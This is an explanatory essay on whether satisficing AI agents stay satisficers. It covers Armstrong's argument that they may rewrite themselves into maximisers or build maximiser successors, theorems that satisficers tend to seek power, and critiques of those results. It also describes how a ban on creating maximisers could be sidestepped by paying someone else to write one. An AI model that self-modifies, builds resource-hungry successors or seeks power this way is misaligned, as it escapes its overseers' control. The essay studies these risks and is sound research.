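Protecting the stock requires a limit on the total catch as well as on each boat's. If all six boats stop fishing in any year when the stock is below 50 tonnes, they miss about one year in six and average 1.67 tonnes each a year, but the stock survives. Somebody has to measure the stock, and the boats have to accept less than the 2 tonnes they consider enough. Nearly everyone also has to follow the rule, because one boat taking 12 tonnes every year would empty the lake even if the other five never fished again.

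## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Each boat on the lake stopped fishing once it had caught its 2 tonnes, because its goal was fixed. An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule or build a successor may not remain a satisficer, even without pressure from other agents.

### Why a satisficer might create a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers. His satisficer is content once its expected score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 9 paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The argument has four steps:

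1. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one.
2. The expected score is therefore at least as high if a maximiser is at work as it is if a satisficer is.
3. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser.
4. If the original plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way.

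Nothing in the satisficer's goal rules this out. Armstrong allows that the second step might not hold if other agents penalise maximisers. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows a related problem. Two satisficers with thresholds of 2 get 3 each, but if both became maximisers that considered only the current round, they would get 1 each and miss their thresholds.

A satisficer can also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that this maximiser might keep gathering resources after the satisficer was satisfied.

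### Would it, or only might it?

The four steps show that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it prefers to. As several participants objected, a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change.

However, it is easier for a satisficer to become a maximiser than the other way round. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, a 2017 post, Armstrong points out that a satisficer may choose any plan a maximiser would, but may also choose a worse plan if it is good enough. Suppose that a satisficer picks an acceptable plan at random once a year and that one in 100 of these plans turns it into a maximiser. Its chance of becoming a maximiser is 1% in any year but 63% over a century. A maximiser would generally have no reason to change back.

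A participant called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to change its decision rule. On a game show, Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins she can either take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she were a maximiser, she would refuse the 9, which would raise her expected prize to (8 + 10)/2 = 9. So she can reach her threshold only by changing her decision rule before the toss.

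But she doesn't have to become a maximiser. Raising her threshold to 9.5 would also make her refuse the 9. She could also keep her threshold if she chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it. Armstrong took the example to show that a satisficer that plans this way would already behave like a maximiser. That is true here because 9 is the highest expected prize available. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally wouldn't need to change. The case is a good reason to apply thresholds to whole plans and to set them below the maximum, but it doesn't show that satisficers generally need to maximise.

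### Three agents with the same threshold

People disagree partly because they use "satisficer" for different agents. Suppose a department has a threshold of 40 papers and three possible plans.

| Plan | Average papers | Chance of at least 40 | Average if papers above 40 don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on: 90% chance of 42, otherwise 38 | 41.6 | 90% | 39.8 |
| One large project: 92% chance of 45, otherwise none | 41.4 | 92% | 36.8 |
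| Untested writing software: 1% chance of 5,000, otherwise none | 50.0 | 1% | 0.4 |

An agent that accepts any plan with a high enough average accepts all three, including the software, which almost always fails. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching 40 chooses the large project. An agent with a capped utility counts papers only up to 40 and maximises the average of that count, so it carries on as before.

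Only the agent that accepts any high enough average is a satisficer in Armstrong's sense. The other two are already maximisers. For example, an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a threshold is maximising the expected value of a utility that equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

No amount is enough for an agent of this kind. Suppose again that the yearly number of papers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.

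| Chance of at least 40 papers | Average needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 46.4 |
| 99% | 51.6 |
| 99.9% | 55.5 |
| 99.99% | 58.6 |
| 99.999% | 61.3 |

To raise its probability of meeting the target from 99.9% to 99.99%, the department must publish about three more papers every year, which prevents nine missed targets in 10,000 years. A head who cares only about the probability will cancel any number of seminars to achieve this. The capped agent will do the same, because its average count rises from 39.9986 to 39.9999. Armstrong says that an agent with a bounded utility might obsessively count its paperclips even after making enough, in case it has made a mistake.

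A designer can avoid this by setting a threshold for the probability too. A department that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success can stop at an average of 48.2 papers. It is then a satisficer about probabilities, so Armstrong's argument applies to it again.

Participants also discussed an agent that must never let its expected score fall below the threshold. It could do this by switching itself off as soon as it was satisfied, because no new information could then lower its estimate.

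### Successors with several thresholds

Several metrics seem to help, because a successor that maximised one might fail on the others. But Armstrong replied that an agent can combine its thresholds into a single score, the smallest margin by which any metric exceeds its threshold, and require that score to be positive on average.

His formula isn't quite equivalent to separate thresholds. Suppose a plan has an even chance of finishing 2 above the papers threshold and 1 below the teaching threshold, or the reverse. Both metrics average half a point above their thresholds, but the smallest surplus is always −1. Averaging each metric's surplus first and then taking the smallest average fixes this. A successor that maximised this corrected score would meet every threshold whenever any plan could.

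The earlier example with three features shows why such a successor is dangerous. An agent that stops at its thresholds for x and y leaves slack for the unmeasured z. A successor that maximises the smaller surplus also meets both thresholds, but it uses the slack to increase x and y and reduces z to zero, as a maximiser of x + y does.

One participant in the discussion replied that the more things an agent measures, the more likely each unmeasured thing is to be tied to a measured one, which would make it harder to neglect. That is plausible when goods support one another, but it doesn't help in this example, where z competes with x and y for resources.

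### Satisficers and power

A satisficer that never creates a maximiser might still seek power. Turner and Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the tendency to seek power, previously shown for maximisers, also holds for satisficers and several other kinds of agent. Power here means the ability to reach many different outcomes, for instance by staying alive.

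They illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. A ghost kills him at once, or he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. There are six possible orders:

- In two of them, death is worth 0. Both fruits pass, so Pac-Man always survives.
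- In the other four, death and one fruit pass. Pac-Man survives half the time.

Survival is therefore more likely than death in two cases, equally likely in four, and never less likely. The caption to the paper's example gives two-thirds as the share of cases that favour survival, which is correct for a maximiser but not for this satisficer.

The word "tend" refers to a count of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli take any utility function and consider every way of shuffling its values among the outcomes. If the set of outcomes that require power contains n copies of the set of outcomes that don't, at least n times as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the game, n is 2, because each fruit counts as a copy of the single ending in which Pac-Man dies.

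The threshold has little effect on the result. Averaged over the six orders, Pac-Man survives two times in three, and would do so even with a threshold of 7, which only the best ending passes. An agent that picked an ending at random would survive just as often, because two of the three endings require survival. The theorem is good evidence that a threshold alone doesn't remove a preference for power, but it doesn't show that thresholds cause one.

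Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer also depends on how it chooses. Picking an outcome at random differs from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. Turner's online announcement of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* lists satisficers with a qualification, "Satisficers (as I formalized them)". The result for quantilisers assumes that every option is equally likely in the base distribution, so it doesn't cover a quantiliser whose base distribution copies people who rarely seek power.

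### From a count to a prediction

A count of shuffled utility functions doesn't measure how likely a real agent is to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to the earlier theorem about maximisers, and it applies equally to satisficers. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these values, 18 make a crime the best option. That doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling.

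Thorstad also imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same kind of count implies that most agents would choose to enter it. Designers could then make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, provided the count is a good guide to what agents do. It is a poor guide if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same.

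Thorstad's positive case for expecting better values is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This tests how a model answers a question, which may differ from how it acts when given a task.

Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build dangerous agents. They note that the results aren't worrying if the agent's goals match human interests, and don't apply if changing its goal wouldn't redirect its choices. The results also prove nothing about how much power an agent would seek. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so a general tendency to seek power predicts little, though the prediction is more useful if the agent has a chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

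### Limits on what a satisficer may become

Upper limits on a metric rule out the simplest form of Armstrong's argument. His *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which has a lower and an upper bound. If a department must average between 40 and 45 papers, a successor that maximised papers and produced 60 would fail. Armstrong claims only that this agent doesn't become a maximiser directly, and he says the design has no direct use.

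Such an agent could still create a maximiser indirectly. It could toss a coin and either build a maximiser that publishes 60 papers or do something that leads to only 25, for an average of 42.5. It could also build a successor that maximises the probability of publishing between 40 and 45 papers, which would keep acquiring resources to become more certain of hitting that range.

An agent that chooses randomly among acceptable plans is unlikely to pick one of these schemes if they are rare in the base distribution, for the same reason that the quantiliser almost never bought fake papers. But a base distribution taken from people provides little information about self-modification, because people can't rewrite their own decision rules.

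The most direct remedy is to forbid the agent from creating maximisers. The SatisfIA researchers mention the rule "do not cause maximization by other agents" but leave it outside the scope of their project. Armstrong calls such a ban "very tricky" to program. A narrow rule might cover only programs the agent writes itself, so the agent could pay someone else to write a maximiser. A broad rule might stop it from buying paper from a firm that maximises its profit.

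*Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart*, a 2024 essay, instead argues that satisficing suits agents with limited resources. It treats pleasure as a measurement to check afterwards, not as something to maximise. For example, someone might reason that sweet food tastes good only because the body needs fuel, and then try to live on olive oil and vitamins. Cravings would be a warning that the theory had left something out. The essay concedes that this doesn't settle what an agent with unlimited computing power should do.

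This reply works well for people, because Armstrong's fourth step assumes that self-modification is simpler than the original plan, and for a person it almost never is. The reply is less reassuring about software that can easily copy and edit itself, even if its computing power is limited. Armstrong adds that a satisficer with limited reasoning might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every good strategy in advance.

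### Is every coherent agent a maximiser?

In its weakest form, the claim that every agent with consistent preferences maximises something is trivially true. Whatever an agent does, we can afterwards define a function that equals 1 for that action and 0 for every other. We could do the same for a stone lying still, so this form of the claim is no reason to think it is pointless to design an agent that doesn't maximise.

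SatisfIA therefore defines a maximiser by its algorithm. An agent is a maximiser if its decision procedure takes an objective function, searches for the action with the highest expected value, and outputs that action. A satisficer that stops at the first acceptable plan doesn't do this, even if someone can later invent a function that its choice maximises.

A stronger version of the claim requires the function to assign a utility to each outcome and to predict choices between gambles by their average utility. A satisficer with a threshold for its average score doesn't fit this description. If the threshold is 40 papers, it accepts a certain 50 and rejects a certain 38. It also accepts an even chance of 50 or 38, since the average is 44. If it regards all acceptable plans as equally good, then its utility function u must satisfy

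u(50) = ½u(50) + ½u(38),

which means that u(50) = u(38). But the agent accepts one and rejects the other, so no such function exists.

Someone who thinks agents should be coherent could reply that this makes the satisficer exploitable. A trader could offer it the even chance in exchange for its certain 50 papers. Whenever it ended up with 38, the trader could charge a fee to restore the 50. The satisficer can avoid this loss without becoming a maximiser by refusing to trade while it is satisfied, but it does need a rule for choosing between acceptable options.

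Defining a maximiser by its algorithm answers the objection that non-maximising agents are impossible, but it doesn't show that such agents are safe. An agent whose own algorithm doesn't maximise can still start a program that does, and a group of aspiration learners can reach the maximum without searching for it.

### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers have debated whether stopping at good enough is rational in itself or only a way of saving effort. Michael Slote defended the first view in 1984, arguing that someone selling a house may reasonably want only a satisfactory price, even if holding out for more had no downside. He extended the idea to ethics, arguing that an act could be right if its consequences were good enough, even if better ones were available.

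Michael Byron replied in 1998 that satisficing is rational only when it serves some larger goal that the person is trying to achieve as well as possible. On this view, a seller who accepts a fair price to save time for other things is maximising overall. If Byron is right, the reason for satisficing determines how stable it is. An agent that stops early to save effort will start maximising once searching takes little effort. But if it stops because it knows its metric is faulty, it has a reason not to build a successor that maximises the metric, since that would work against what it actually wants.

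Besides a threshold, that second agent needs some idea of the true objective, or at least a way to give weight to the possibility that the metric is wrong. Armstrong's satisficer has neither, because it considers only its score.

In 2006, Ben Bradley argued against satisficing as a theory of right action because it permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. If publishing 40 papers is good enough and a department is about to publish 45, its head can destroy five of them and still have an acceptable result. Some defenders allow people to fall short of the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argued that this doesn't solve the problem.

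Bradley's objection concerns ethics, but it also applies to a machine that chooses at random among acceptable plans. Such a machine might waste resources or undo useful work as long as the total stayed above its threshold. A designer could add a rule that discards any plan that does worse than another on some metric and no better on the rest. But with a single metric, that rule leaves only the plan with the highest score, so the satisficer becomes a maximiser.
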